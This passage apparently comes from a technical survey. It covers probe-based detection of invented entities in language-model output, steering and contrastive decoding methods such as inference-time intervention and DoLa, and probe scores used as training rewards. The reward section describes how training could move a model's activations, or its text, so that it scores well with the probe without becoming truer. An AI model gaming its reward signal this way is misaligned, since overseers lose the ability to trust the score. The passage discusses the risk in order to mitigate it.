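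The labels limit what the scores mean. A language model with web search marked each entity as supported or not, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 84%. In a test with planted errors, it caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities. If mistakes occur at these rates whatever the activation, an entity with a probability $q$ of being invented gets the label "invented" with probability

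$$0.806\,q + 0.158\,(1 - q) = 0.158 + 0.648\,q$$

A probe that predicted the labels perfectly would therefore output 0.16 for an entity that is certainly real and 0.81 for one that is certainly invented. Getting the probability that an entity is invented would require inverting this formula or, better, recalibrating the probe on hand-checked labels.

An entity score is about words the model has already written, so it isn't a prefix value, but a high score puts an upper limit on one. If an entity has a 0.6 chance of being invented and the model never retracts it, the finished text has at most a 0.4 chance of being free of invented entities. A low score doesn't set a lower limit, because the next sentence may contain a false name. A search could use high scores to drop bad beginnings early, but it would need something else to recognize promising ones.

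Obeso and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which the model stops writing and says "I don't know" as soon as any token scores above a threshold. On the hard factual questions of SimpleQA, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but any threshold that meaningfully reduced false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. They consider that too large a loss for practical use. Going back to the token before the suspect name and trying another continuation might lose fewer correct answers, but they didn't test this.

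### Changing the text as the model writes it

Steering methods produce one text and compare no candidates. *Inference-time intervention*, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses probes on the outputs of attention heads to find a direction associated with truthful answers. During generation it adds a multiple of that direction to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\theta$$

Marks and Tegmark made the same kind of change to test whether a model uses a probe's direction, and it changed the model's verdict on a statement. When the change is used to steer generated text, it has to improve every sentence of an answer, and shifting activations by a fixed amount in one direction may affect grammar, relevance or reasoning as well as truth.

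*DoLa*, short for decoding by contrasting layers, changes the token probabilities and needs no labels. It converts the activations of an earlier layer into next-token probabilities and favors tokens whose probability has risen by the final layer. Suppose that after a question about the capital of Australia, an earlier layer gives "Sydney" 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.1, and the final layer still gives "Sydney" 0.5 but gives "Canberra" 0.4. DoLa picks "Canberra" because its log probability has risen by log 4, or about 1.4, while that of "Sydney" hasn't changed. The method is based on the idea that factual knowledge tends to enter in the later layers, but it doesn't check whether the token with the largest rise is true.

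DoLa had small effects in recent tests. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, ran it on 417 questions from TruthfulQA. Compared with greedy decoding, it left the share of truthful answers unchanged for Qwen2.5-3B, and raised it by 0.9 percentage points (about four questions) for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.2 points for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

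The paper's own method stores short passages from true answers along with the logits that followed them. When the last eight tokens of a new answer resemble a stored passage, it adds the stored logits to the current ones. Truthfulness rose by 2.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and by 1.7 for the larger one. Another language model graded the answers, and the test had so few questions that these gains are close to what chance could produce.

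Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, found that DoLa can make answers worse, and used a probe to limit the damage. Their probe combines the activations of all layers at the last token. The system generates an answer by greedy decoding and replaces it with a DoLa answer only if the probe flags the greedy answer as false. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

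| Model and questions | Greedy | DoLa always | DoLa when the probe flags the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, TriviaQA | 57.3 | 48.6 | 56.3 |
| Llama-7B, StrategyQA | 60.0 | 64.0 | 65.9 |
| Alpaca-7B, TriviaQA | 34.2 | 33.8 | 41.9 |
| Alpaca-7B, StrategyQA | 43.4 | 60.5 | 64.8 |
| Vicuna-7B, TriviaQA | 14.6 | 28.3 | 31.0 |

All three models are from 2023. In the first row, the probe prevented most of the damage, but greedy decoding was still slightly better. In the other four rows, the combination beat both parts. Suresh and colleagues report similar gains when the replacement is an ordinary random sample, so much of the benefit seems to come from having a second candidate and a probe to decide when to use it.

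The program can also score the replacement and decline to answer if the probe flags that too. For Llama-7B on TriviaQA, it declined 26.4% of the questions and got 71.3% of the rest right. Declining whenever the probe flagged the first answer gave 75.6% accuracy on the questions it answered, but left 36.0% unanswered.

### Scores as training rewards

Search repeats its computation for every question. A developer could instead use the score as a reward in training, so that the model learns to write high-scoring text. The general risk is that a score that tracks truth in ordinary text may stop tracking it once training has pushed the text toward high scores. Best-of-N has the same weakness, but it can only choose among texts that the original model writes, while training can move the model toward texts it would almost never have written before.

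A probe adds its own risk if it uses the activations of the model being trained. For example, the three-weight probe with $w = (1.2, -0.8, 0.5)$ gave "Alfred Wallace" a credence of 0.30 as the author of *The Origin of Species*. Adding $0.96w$ to the activation raises the credence to 0.80 without changing the answer. Training that adjusts the network directly to raise the probe's output could produce such a shift. Computing the score with a frozen copy of the original model prevents this, because only a change in the text can then change the score, but the model can still learn to write text that exploits the probe's mistakes.

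Obeso and colleagues trained adapters to improve detection, not to make answers more truthful, but the adapters also change the activations from which the model generates text. When the model was only weakly constrained, some versions became more likely to admit uncertainty, though they noticed this only in examples. To keep the model's behavior stable, they added a penalty for departing from its original next-token probabilities. At a moderate penalty, the probabilities hardly changed, accuracy on MMLU was preserved, and a separate language model preferred the new responses to the original ones 52.8% of the time. The AUROC for detecting invented entities was still 0.89.

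Zhang and colleagues trained two small models with rewards from judges that read the text, sampling eight answers to each question and reinforcing the ones that scored above the others. They compared true-or-false verdicts on each point of the rubric with ratings from 0 to 10. With the stronger of two judges, ratings led to better models in seven of eight comparisons, although they agreed less often with reference labels. Ratings produce fewer ties, and a model trained this way learns nothing from a question when all eight answers get the same reward. A probe's continuous output would also produce fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts.

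In these experiments, a stronger model that took no part in training graded the results, partly on datasets that the training hadn't used. This guards against a model that has only learned to score well with one judge. It guards less well against false claims, because the grader applied rubrics too.

Kwok and colleagues also used their averaged ratings as a reward when training Qwen3-8B on math problems. The model reached the same performance with about 10% fewer attempts than when it was rewarded for correct answers alone. Because the math problems have known answers, researchers can check whether such a reward still leads to correct solutions. The equivalent check for a probe that rewards true prose is to have people label new samples from the trained model and remeasure the probe's AUROC and calibration on them.
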